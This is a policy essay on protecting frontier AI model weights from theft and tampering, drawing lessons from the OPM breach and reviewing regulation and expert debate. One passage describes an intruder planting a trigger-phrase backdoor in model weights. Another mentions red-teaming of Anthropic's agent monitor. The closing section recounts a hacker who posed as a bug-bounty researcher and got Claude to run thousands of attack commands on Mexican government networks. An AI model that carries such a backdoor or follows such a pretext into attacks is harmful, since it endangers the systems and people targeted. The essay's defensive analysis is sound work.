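Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported the four-month average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the October figure, which is based on GLM-5.3. The lag may differ for other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, but an independent index ranked Kimi K3 lower.

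A lag measured today differs slightly from a shelf life. The lag Raschka gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore had a shelf life of 64 days, from its release to the publication of an open-weight equal. Its successor, Fable 5.2, still had no open-weight equal on 3 December.

A stolen model's shelf life also depends on when it was stolen. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the lag stays at three months, a model stolen two months before its release has a shelf life of five months, while one stolen two months after release has one month left. In cybersecurity, where the lag is six and a half months, the same thefts would leave eight and a half months and four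 and a half months.

A slow theft leaves the thief less time to use the weights before they become outdated. At 1 megabit per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days. If the thief started on the day of the model's release, an open-weight model might match it overall before he finished. An egress limit can therefore be useful even if it only delays the theft by a few months.

### Whether fast progress makes theft less serious

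If a model will have a free equivalent in three months, a thief gains only a three-month lead, while risking exposure and spending money that could have gone into his own research. On this view, a company should worry much less about losing weights than a government should about losing clearance files, which stay useful for decades. The company could also relax its protection of older models once open-weight models match them.

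However, a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used it to build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The model identified the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and a victim only had to load a web page. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

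These examples show that a model can do harm after it falls behind, but they are less informative about theft. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, so a thief with an equally capable stolen model would add little to the danger. The harm specific to theft comes earlier, while only defenders have the stronger model. AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that models with similar abilities were available to attackers. A state that stole Mythos Preview's weights in April could have begun looking for the same flaws about five months sooner, before the software's owners had fixed them.

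After a theft, the company can still help reduce the harm the stolen model could do to others by giving more defenders access to its own copy and telling them which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily. This is the nearest thing to revoking a capability, but the company has to know about the theft first. It also works better for software than for biology, because defenders can patch software but have no comparable way to fix people's vulnerability to disease.

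The short shelf life of a stolen model also limits the damage only if the thief copies one model and leaves. At OPM, the second intruder stayed in the network for months after the agency thought it had expelled everyone. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. An intruder who remained in its systems during that time could have copied each new model and would never have fallen three months behind. A company that finds evidence of one theft should therefore prioritize finding any remaining access over estimating what the lost model was worth.

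A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a thief's researchers use the stolen model for three months. If it makes them 10 per cent faster, he gains about nine days. If it makes them three times as fast, they do nine months' work and he gains six months, which is longer than the lead he stole. These speeds are invented, and a thief with few chips would be nearer the lower one, but the higher one becomes more plausible as models come closer to automating AI research.

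A brief advantage can also produce permanent gains. A thief who stole a model that had found the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 might ask it to find them again. Even if he used them for only three months before everyone changed their encryption, he would still know whatever he had read.

The short lag between frontier and open-weight models may not last. It depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and US agencies believe that distillation from American models has helped several Chinese developers keep up. If AI companies got better at preventing distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. Fast progress is a good reason to spend less on guarding a model that already has an open-weight equal, but not on guarding the newest model.

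### Altered records and altered weights

OPM's count of 21.5 million people covers only the data that the intruders copied. It does not cover any false clearances they may have granted, a possibility a source raised with Krebs on Security. No public evidence suggests that they granted any, but one false clearance could do more damage than thousands of stolen files because its holder could keep supplying new secrets.

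An owner can reverse an alteration, unlike a theft, if he finds it and has a reliable older copy. OPM could compare a suspicious file with a backup or ask the investigator who wrote the original report. Knowing which backups to trust is difficult, because an intruder who went unnoticed for 343 days could have altered a record at any point in that time, and every later backup would contain the change.

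An intruder who can write to an AI company's storage could replace a model's weights with a slightly retrained version. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the input and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Nobody can find such a change by reading through a trillion weights, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase. If staff used the altered model to write software or review security alarms, the intruder would in effect have an insider at the company.

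An egress limit does not stop an attacker from tampering with a model, because the data travels inwards. The amount of data may also be small, since engineers often change a model's behaviour with a small add-on instead of a whole new set of weights. An add-on of 10 million numbers at two bytes each is 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte model.

The company can detect later changes to a finished model with a hash, a short code calculated from the entire file that changes if even one number in the file does. The company would calculate the hash when training ends, store it where nobody who can alter the weights can reach it, and have every machine check it before loading the model. But if the intruder had already tampered with the training data or the training program, the altered model would still match its hash. To recover, the company would have to repeat the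 training from a copy saved before the intruder arrived. It therefore needs to keep some early copies and a record of the data and code used in each later stage.

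## Why known weaknesses stayed open

An owner can't take back files that a thief has copied, so it has to fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. OPM's inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its director, had reported serious security problems in every annual review since 2007.

### Eight years of warnings

The inspector general classed OPM's management of security as a "material weakness", the most serious kind of finding. The 2009 review blamed a lack of leadership, policy and guidance. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript of the June 2015 hearing, Michael Esser, the assistant inspector general for audits, traced the problem to OPM's program offices running their own computer systems. He said the people in charge of security there often had no technical background and did the work on top of another full-time job, while the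 chief information officer was responsible for protecting the systems but often had no control over them.

In 2012 the chief information officer's staff objected to the finding, arguing in part that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year. The inspector general replied that numerous incidents had exposed such data. Even if true, the objection would have been weak, because an agency with few logs could easily miss a loss. Investigators later dated the earliest known intrusion to July 2012.

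By November 2014 OPM had put the chief information officer in charge of security across the agency, and the inspector general had moved its security management to a less serious category of weakness. But he reported another material weakness, in authorisations. Before running a system, an agency is supposed to check that it meets security standards and formally authorise it, then repeat this periodically. In 2014, 11 of the 21 OPM systems due for a new authorisation did not get one.

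The 11 systems were among OPM's 47 major systems, and two of them supported more than 65 per cent of all the systems OPM operated. Five of the 11 belonged to the chief information officer's own office. OPM also had no complete list of its servers and databases. It scanned servers for flaws, but did some scans incorrectly and missed some servers.

The inspector general had also raised the authorisation problem before, in 2010 and 2011, and dropped it in 2012 after OPM improved. After the breach, OPM paused authorisations again while it modernised its network, and Esser expected the number of unauthorised systems to grow.

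It is hard to know how much an up-to-date authorisation would have helped. When the inspector general recommended on 12 November 2014 that Archuleta consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, the second intruder had already copied the background files. He took the personnel records on 15 December and the fingerprints the following March, but a shutdown would have stopped those thefts only if it had covered the systems he used. The lack of multi-factor authentication did more direct harm. The White House budget office had told agencies in 2011 to make staff log in with smart cards, but the inspector general reported in 2014 that OPM still did not require this.

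### Money, authority and consequences

One explanation for these delays is that organisations repair a known weakness only when someone can compel them to. OPM's case is consistent with this, even though federal law already required it to protect its systems. Several officials and agencies shared the power to enforce that duty, and none of them used it effectively before the theft.

| Who | Power over OPM's security | Use before the theft became public |
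|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Could audit, publish findings and recommend changes | Reported serious weaknesses every year from 2007 |
| Chief information officer | Responsible for security, but with little control over many systems until 2014 | Let five systems in their own office go without authorisation |
| Director | Could shut systems down and change priorities | Began modernising but declined to shut systems down |
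| White House budget office | Set government-wide policy and oversaw compliance | Called for smart-card logins in 2011, but OPM did not comply |
| Department of Homeland Security | Provided shared security tools and measured agencies' progress | Supplied Einstein, which missed the second intruder |
| Congress | Controlled funding and could demand testimony | Opened its main investigation after the theft |

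A shortage of money was part of the problem. Archuleta asked Congress for an extra $21 million for 2016 to modernise OPM's network, and some old systems could not run newer security tools. But the shortage does not explain the missing smart-card logins well, because most federal employees already had the cards.

In 2015, a deadline got agencies to make quick progress on a known weakness. In June, the budget office launched a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint", in which agencies had to fix critical flaws, restrict administrators' accounts and speed up multi-factor authentication. At the end of July, Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, reported that the share of civilian agencies' users with strong authentication had risen from 42 to 72 per cent. The budget office had been asking for strong authentication since 2011, and the sprint changed neither the identity cards used for it nor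 the law.

The sprint is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that OPM had mainly lacked a deadline with consequences. Agency heads had just watched Congress question Archuleta about millions of stolen files, and fear of being questioned next may have motivated them as much as the deadline did. The inspector general could not have created that pressure on his own, because an agency head who ignored his recommendations risked little more than another critical report.

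### What remained open after 2015

Other repairs took much longer than smart-card logins. GAO made 80 recommendations to OPM in four reports between 2015 and 2017. By September 2018, more than three years after the theft became public, OPM had still not carried out 29 of them. These included encrypting passwords and ending the use of shared administrator accounts.

These counts measure risk only roughly, because one shared administrator account may be more dangerous than twenty overdue documents. They show that OPM kept working through the list after the hearings ended, but slowly, even though the damage from these weaknesses was well known.

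In 2019 the government moved background investigations from OPM to the Defense Department. In June 2024 GAO found that the department had not fully planned security for the systems used in that work, and made 13 further recommendations. The department had taken on much the same security work as OPM and had not finished it. An AI company that moved its weights to a better-run cloud provider or a new team would likewise still have weaknesses to fix.

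### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. According to Faisal's summary of the article, Reuters could not independently verify the report.

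Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". "We have been warning about this for years," she said. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security didn't match the dangers they describe. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

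Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because an outsider can read a company's published policies and interview former staff, but cannot see whether a rule about access to weights works. The rating could therefore be too low if Anthropic has undisclosed defences, or too high if its disclosed defences have gaps.

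*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts the leading companies at about SL3. This estimate adds little support because it may rest on the same public evidence.

The dispute matters less for state attackers, because Anthropic has published much the same conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes protections designed to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is, the report excludes sophisticated insiders and states using chains of new zero-days, and Anthropic says neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop them. SL3, RAND's third security level, is supposed to cover insiders, so excluding sophisticated ones may also help explain a rating just below it.

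Anthropic has substantial defences. Besides egress limits, its ten listed controls include two-party approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of approved programs and a rule that cloud administrators must prove their identity again every hour. An intruder who had only a contractor's password, as the one at OPM did, would probably have much more trouble at Anthropic.

But Anthropic expects the task to get harder, so a company could close many of its current weaknesses and still fall behind. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks AI models are improving faster than defences.

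The August report also describes slow repairs. Early in 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and by August Anthropic had fixed only some of them. The monitoring also did not cover every employee or every use of Anthropic's sensitive computers. These weaknesses concern AI agents that misbehave rather than thieves, so they provide little direct evidence about the security of the weights. But they show that Anthropic, like OPM, has known problems that it has not finished fixing.

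OPM had neglected ordinary measures that other organisations already used, so the comparison with AI companies is limited. AI companies often cannot buy finished versions of the measures that would stop a top intelligence service, such as accelerators that protect weights from someone who controls the building. An order can make a company install hardware keys within weeks, but the company can't install a chip that hasn't been developed.

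### A security policy the company can rewrite

Anthropic's security commitments come mainly from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The company published the policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A company that writes its own policy can set stricter rules than any law does, but it can also relax them when they become inconvenient.

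In May 2025, about a week before it activated its current level of protection, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that this level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic made this change because it thought the higher security levels might be impossible to reach alone and found that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. It cited RAND's view that protection against states would require help from the national security community.

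The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. That criticism has force, because a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep. But a company that left a promise in place when it could not meet it would have to either stop developing models while its rivals continued or claim to be safer than it was. Anthropic's admission that it can't stop state attackers is more useful to governments than a vague assurance would be. Still, the admission does not oblige anyone to close the gap. OPM's inspector general published similar admissions for eight years while known weaknesses stayed open.

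### Auditors without power

The US government's main response so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

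Hiring the auditors a month before the standards are due saves time, but the auditors will have to start without an agreed set of controls to check. The accord will help protect weights only if those standards include a target for weight security, such as the class of attacker a company must be able to stop. Otherwise an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows its own procedures, even if those procedures don't cover attacks by states.

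Auditors also need access and the freedom to publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from misbehaving models. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers can't know how often such a right discourages criticism in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, now that Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

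Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August one, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Companies can also find weaknesses by rewarding outsiders for reporting them. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such a programme can find flaws that staff have missed, but the company still decides which to repair and how quickly.

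OPM's inspector general had advantages that a hired auditor may lack. OPM could not replace him with someone more agreeable, he had access to its systems, and he published his findings every year. Even so, weaknesses he reported stayed open. The accord's auditors would have more effect if a serious finding automatically triggered consequences, such as a repair deadline and a report to a government body that could restrict the model's use until the company fixed the problem.

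Members of Congress have also asked questions, but a letter from a member cannot force a reply. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar sent the company a letter, then a follow-up listing questions the company had failed to answer fully, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The House committee that investigated OPM could issue subpoenas, but the night before its June 2015 hearing, the contractor USIS still refused an invitation to testify.

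### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

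The act makes a company keep its published promises but lets the company choose what to promise. If a developer's framework openly excludes state attackers, the developer can be vulnerable to them without breaking its promises. Companies must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy service could therefore copy a model and use it quietly, and the company would not have to report the theft under that heading.

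The European Union's AI Act is broader and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is large enough to affect a security budget.

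The Act does not define "adequate". An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, asks each company to name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company should expect. Developers of frontier models should expect attacks by states, but the code does not require security equivalent to SL4 or SL5. The code is stricter about reporting than California's act. A company should tell the authorities about a serious breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, whereas OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

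Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes legal obligations for frontier developers in the United States. The company has a commercial interest in such a law because its rivals would have to bear similar costs, though that does not make the proposal wrong. A company that moves its best model to an isolated network slows its own researchers, and it can accept the delay more easily if its competitors have to do the same.

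Nobody can meet SL5 today, so a law demanding it now would fail. Legislators could require the measures that already exist, with short deadlines, and set later dates for those that need new chips and buildings. Someone with access would also have to test the results. Federal law already bound OPM, but the agency failed to meet the requirements for years because it faced so few consequences for missing them.

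### Who should pay

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that strong security could be very expensive for AI companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, and argues that this gives companies the wrong incentives.

Much of the harm from a theft of model weights would fall on people outside the company that held them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of protections costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business, the protections save it an average of $100 million a year, so it will not buy them. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the total saving averages $600 million a year, twice the cost of the protections. A company can reach the wrong decision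 in this way without being careless or dishonest.

Legislators could correct this by requiring the protections, and the companies and their customers would then pay for them. That seems right for measures companies can already buy, such as hardware keys, monitoring and staff vetting. These companies spend billions on computing, and taxpayers have little reason to cover the ordinary costs of protecting a profitable product.

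The case for public money is stronger for measures against the most capable intelligence services. Nobody expects a private firm to defend itself against a foreign army. Only a government can check job applicants against secret files, warn of an operation it has discovered by spying, or use its own best hackers to test a data centre's defences. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a partnership that combines government resources with the companies' expertise, but warns that government involvement also has risks. A government that pays for security may want access to the models, and officials who depend on a company's technology may be reluctant to punish it.

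A subsidy for data centre security would also need conditions. At the 2015 hearing, Chaffetz complained that the government had spent almost $80 billion on information technology in a year and still had systems that did not work. A subsidy paid only after a data centre passed an attack test would be harder to waste than one paid in advance, but the company would have to finance the construction first.

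### Buildings and chips

Several of the strongest protections must be built into a building or chip before it is used. To meet the SL5 Task Force's goal of switching on SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, a company would need to have already finished most of the construction and hardware work when it made that decision.

A chip maker decides early in the design how the chip will isolate its memory and where it will store secret keys, because these features are built into the circuits. Engineers then check the design, make samples, correct faults and start mass production. The whole process commonly takes two to four years. If AI companies agreed on their requirements in early 2027, the chips would probably arrive between 2029 and 2031. Software could not fully replace these features in the meantime, because they are meant to protect the weights from someone who controls the host computer's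 software.

One company's order may be too small to persuade a chip maker to change its design, particularly if the changes slow the chip or take up space that could hold more processing units. Several AI companies could place a joint order, or a government could promise to buy a certain number of the redesigned chips. Either would give the chip maker a reason to start work before any law required them.

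Physical protections are also hard to add to a building later. Shielding against radio signals goes into the walls, and the rooms need controlled entrances and protected routes for cables. Adding these to a working data centre could require shutting down and moving thousands of machines. If the company rents space from a cloud provider, it has to get the requirements into the contract before the provider settles the building plans.

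Suppose the extra security work adds 2 per cent to the price of a $10 billion data centre, or $200 million. A company that does the work may never need the strongest protection, and the money will then look wasted. But if it skips the work and later trains a model that a state would put its full effort into stealing, it would have to delay using the model, perhaps for two years while it built a safer site, or use it without being able to protect it. With competitors close behind, the company would be strongly tempted to use the model anyway.

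OPM started rebuilding its network too late. Seymour told the 2015 hearing that the agency had begun planning a modern network after the March 2014 intrusion and expected to finish its basic structure in autumn 2015. The second intruder had entered and left OPM's systems before then.

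## Whether these breaches predict a state's attack on an AI company

The intruder who copied OPM's clearance files got in with a contractor's password, after years of warnings about ordinary weaknesses. That might seem hopeful for AI companies, because they can fix ordinary weaknesses. The argument runs as follows:

1. States have stolen identity data by simple means, such as stolen passwords and flaws with available fixes.
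2. Attackers use the cheapest route that works.
3. AI companies leave similar routes open.
4. Basic security would therefore stop most thefts of model weights by states.

The fourth statement does not follow from the first three, because it also assumes that a state gives up when easy methods of attack fail. Government breaches provide little evidence about whether states do this, since easy methods nearly always worked.

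### Which of the thieves were states

There is no public evidence that a state carried out most of these thefts. A contract worker took Israel's register home, hackers boasted about the Philippine voter database, and police in Tallinn arrested a suspect over Estonia's ID photographs. Even attackers with modest resources could get the data, so a state could probably have done the same. But these cases don't show which methods states choose.

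Officials attributed the thefts at OPM, Equifax and the UK Electoral Commission to China. Those intruders got in with a password or through flaws that already had fixes. The Onnara intruders in South Korea also used stolen credentials, but it is unclear which government, if any, they worked for. The first premise therefore rests on three or four cases.

States also use elaborate methods against governments. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the main author of RAND's report on model weights, discusses one example, the SolarWinds operation. The operation began in 2019, and investigators believe a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service carried it out.

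SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. According to Nevo, its attackers broke into companies that resell Microsoft products, because resellers often keep some access to their customers' systems. They then used a flaw in Microsoft's login protocol to collect usernames and passwords, which is probably how they reached SolarWinds. There they tampered with the system that assembles programmers' files into a finished product, so that it added a backdoor that didn't appear in the programmers' own code.

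About 18,000 organisations installed the altered update. The attackers picked more than 200 of them, including several US government departments, for further malware and controlled each of those attacks by hand. They went unnoticed for about 14 months.

An enclave for model weights that accepted only signed programs could have let this update in, because SolarWinds itself had signed it. Isolation would have helped more, because the malware waited about two weeks and then contacted an outside server for instructions, which it could not have done from a network with no outside connection.

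### What "cheapest" means to a state

The second premise is plausible, but the easiest route for a state may be an advanced one. Nevo describes Chinese rules that require anyone with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable state can also break into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software makers, which gives it a steady supply of zero-days. Using one of these may be easier than tricking an employee who has a hardware key. A clumsy attack with a stolen password could also be discovered, and the state could then lose access that took years to build.

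Distillation is another cheap way to imitate a frontier model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the six accused Chinese companies drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A rival satisfied with an imitation doesn't need to break in, so those who still try to steal the weights probably need the original and may be willing to pay more for it than the average attacker.

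### Whether AI companies leave the same routes open

Good evidence supports the third premise for the first step of an attack. Three researchers entered OpenAI through a forum, and a Discord group used Anthropic's restricted model through a contractor's access. Nevo considers machine learning software and hardware "shockingly insecure" compared with other kinds. Companies rush products to market, and usually nobody audits the chips' built-in software. Some widely used tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

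Nevo said this in 2024, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since added many controls. None of these cases shows an outsider reaching a frontier company's weights. Basic security would make the first step of an attack harder, but the difficulty of the later steps depends more on how the company stores and uses the weights.

### The breaches nobody discovered

Counts of breaches include only those that somebody has found. Nevo says that defenders understand attacks by amateurs and lone professionals well because they see tens of thousands of them a year. They see fewer by organised groups, and he describes "huge uncertainty" about the most capable states.

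Some state methods have stayed secret for more than a decade. In the late 1980s, academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by studying how changes in the input affect the output. IBM later revealed that its staff had known about it since the mid-1970s and that the National Security Agency had known even earlier. Human spies can also go undetected for years. Ana Montes passed US intelligence secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001, much longer than the second intruder's 343 days at OPM.

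An invented example shows how much uneven disclosure could distort the public record. Suppose states carry out 100 successful thefts, 60 by simple means and 40 by advanced ones. The public eventually learns of half the simple thefts but only one in 20 of the advanced ones. The public record would then contain 30 simple thefts and 2 advanced ones, so advanced thefts would make up about 6% of the known cases instead of 40%.

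| | Simple means | Advanced means | Share by simple means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Thefts the public knows about | 30 | 2 | 94% |

Out of 100 thefts, basic security would prevent at most 60, though someone who relied on the public cases would expect it to prevent 94. If half of the 60 blocked attackers then switched to an advanced method, and half of those succeeded, they would carry out another 15 thefts, so the total would fall from 100 to 55. That is still a large improvement for measures as cheap as hardware keys and prompt repairs, but a company that relied on the public cases would be much less safe than it expected.

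### If OPM had required a second login factor in 2013

If OPM had required all users, including contractors, to log in with a smart card as well as a password by the end of 2013, the second intruder's login of 7 May 2014 would have failed. The theft was preventable in that sense, but Nevo says the same of every specific attack once it is known. Defense is difficult because so many other attacks could take the place of the one that was blocked.

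The OPM intruder would have had several ways around a rule requiring employees to log in with a card. Someone had been inside OPM's network as early as July 2012, and a new login rule doesn't remove an existing backdoor. Malware on an employee's computer can also act through his session once he has inserted his card. OPM hadn't properly scanned some of its servers for flaws. The intruder could also have looked for background files at the contractors who helped compile them.

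Delaying the attackers would have helped OPM only if the delay was long enough, and seven months might not have been. OPM installed the tool that later exposed the intrusion in December 2014, seven months after the attackers logged in. If they had first logged in that December and worked at the same pace, they would have started copying background files in early February 2015. OPM discovered the real intrusion in mid-April, so the attackers might still have had ten weeks to copy files, longer than they seem to have needed in 2014.

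With a second login factor in place, the attackers would therefore probably have stolen the files later and by another route, and they might have taken fewer. They might also have failed, since each new attempt would have given OPM another chance to detect them. An AI company gains more from such a delay than OPM would have, because a model usually loses value faster than a clearance file, which is worth almost as much a year later.

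### A target without a cheap route

The attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is a closer test of what a state does when it has no easy way in. Iran had isolated the plant's network from the internet. The attackers used Stuxnet, malware that could spread through USB sticks, printers and shared folders, and that relied on at least four zero-days. The malware made the plant's centrifuges damage themselves. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* attributes the sabotage to Israel and the United States and gives its reported cost as about a billion dollars.

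Stuxnet shows that a state may take a much harder route if it cares enough about the target. Nevo names several other programs that have crossed air gaps on USB sticks, including PlugX, which the second intruder also used at OPM. But sabotage like Stuxnet requires only getting a small program in, while stealing weights also requires getting terabytes out. Malware that hides on USB sticks could carry that much data only if staff often took large drives out of the enclave and nobody checked them.

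### Nevo's case for how hard states are to stop

Nevo starts from the complexity of computers. A system has millions of physical and conceptual parts, and its owner has never heard of about 98 per cent of them. Many of these parts can undermine the whole system's security if they fail. An attacker can enter through the heating system, an infected update or a charging cable with a hidden transmitter, which anyone can buy for $180. Nevo presents past breaches as a result of this complexity. Attackers got into Iran's secret nuclear programme and most US agencies, including most of those responsible for national security. He concludes that it is "really, really hard" to secure a system against a determined and well-funded attacker.

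Defenders usually put several layers of security one behind another. If each of three independent layers has a one in ten chance of failing, an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. Nevo supports this approach but points out that, while the calculation works for an attacker with one or two zero-days, a state with 50 or 100 may have one for every layer.

Nevo thinks defenders can sometimes stop states, because states have sometimes wanted information and failed to get it. Better security raises the attacker's costs, which reduces both the number of organisations that can attack and their chance of success. He therefore disagrees with the experts RAND consulted who think defence is hopeless, but also with those who think standard practice is enough, a view he says the known breaches refute.

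Nevo's list of breached agencies is weaker evidence about the best-protected systems. A large agency runs many networks, and an intruder in one may be far from its most valuable secrets. For example, *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 intruders breached a network that the CIA and ODNI use to gather intelligence from public sources, but no classified material leaked. Nevo himself notes that the SolarWinds attackers could take some of the Pentagon's documents but not all of them. An AI company needs to know how often states reach the most closely guarded files, which a count of breached agencies doesn't measure.

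### Brundage's case against pessimism

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks companies can't protect AI systems from states, or that protection would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes the view seriously and cites the thefts at OPM and the sabotage at Natanz as reasons for it. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. AI companies depend on complicated software from many suppliers, and their staff resent even company phones and two-factor logins.

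AI companies also compete closely. A company could not accept security measures that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. A general requirement for US security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers these companies depend on. A company with weak security might never face consequences, because the public might not learn of a theft.

Brundage narrows the goal to protecting the weights of companies' most important models. He thinks companies can do this because the files are large enough for a limit on outgoing data to slow a thief, and few people need direct access to them. He expects companies to lose many of their ideas, which a person can remember and repeat in a sentence.

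Brundage also names things that people have protected well. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, yet no terrorist has stolen one and destroyed a city with it. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect root keys that billions of people rely on and that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. He argues that attackers usually succeed through faulty software or careless people and seldom reach a well-designed vault. He wants weights kept in something like a vault, where only approved kinds of data can pass through the cables and several people must sign off on any transfer of the files.

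He wants governments and companies to share the cost. Governments could fund chips that protect weights during use, and philanthropists could help pay for free, well-tested designs for interfaces that let staff work with a model without copying it. He accepts that distillation would remain possible, but thinks an attacker will sometimes need the original weights.

Both comparisons have limits. A root key is tiny and can stay offline most of the time, while thousands of chips may need a model's weights all day. Guards would notice a missing warhead but not a copied file. The record of successes, like the record of breaches, also misses undetected thefts, because a root key that a state has secretly copied and never used looks just like a safe one. An intruder can also misuse a key without stealing it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites, got its signing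 system to issue hundreds of false certificates.

Nevo and Brundage mostly disagree about what to compare weights with. Nevo compares them with a large organisation's computer network, and Brundage with a purpose-built vault. No AI company has finished such a vault, so Nevo's comparison fits better for now. Brundage makes a good case that companies could change this, but he gives no example of anyone protecting such a large, constantly used file from a state that badly wanted it.

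### The attack on Mexican agencies

AI may be making attacks easier than they were when these breaches happened. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported in February 2026 that an unknown hacker had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies for about a month, starting in December. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, officials' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, a number well above Mexico's population.

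The hacker first told Claude he was looking for flaws in return for a reward, as many organisations invite people to do. When he asked it to delete logs, Claude replied that an honest researcher would have no reason to do so. He then stopped arguing and gave Claude detailed instructions. After that, Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests. Gambit found that the attack exploited at least 20 flaws. It also said the hacker used ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks, but OpenAI said its tools had refused.

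The extent of the theft is uncertain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and the tax authority dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the same day, so it had a reason to want publicity. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that someone misused Claude but doesn't confirm the figure of 150 gigabytes.

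Gambit doesn't think a foreign government was responsible. It found the attack because the hacker's conversations with Claude were publicly accessible, a mistake a competent intelligence service would be less likely to make.

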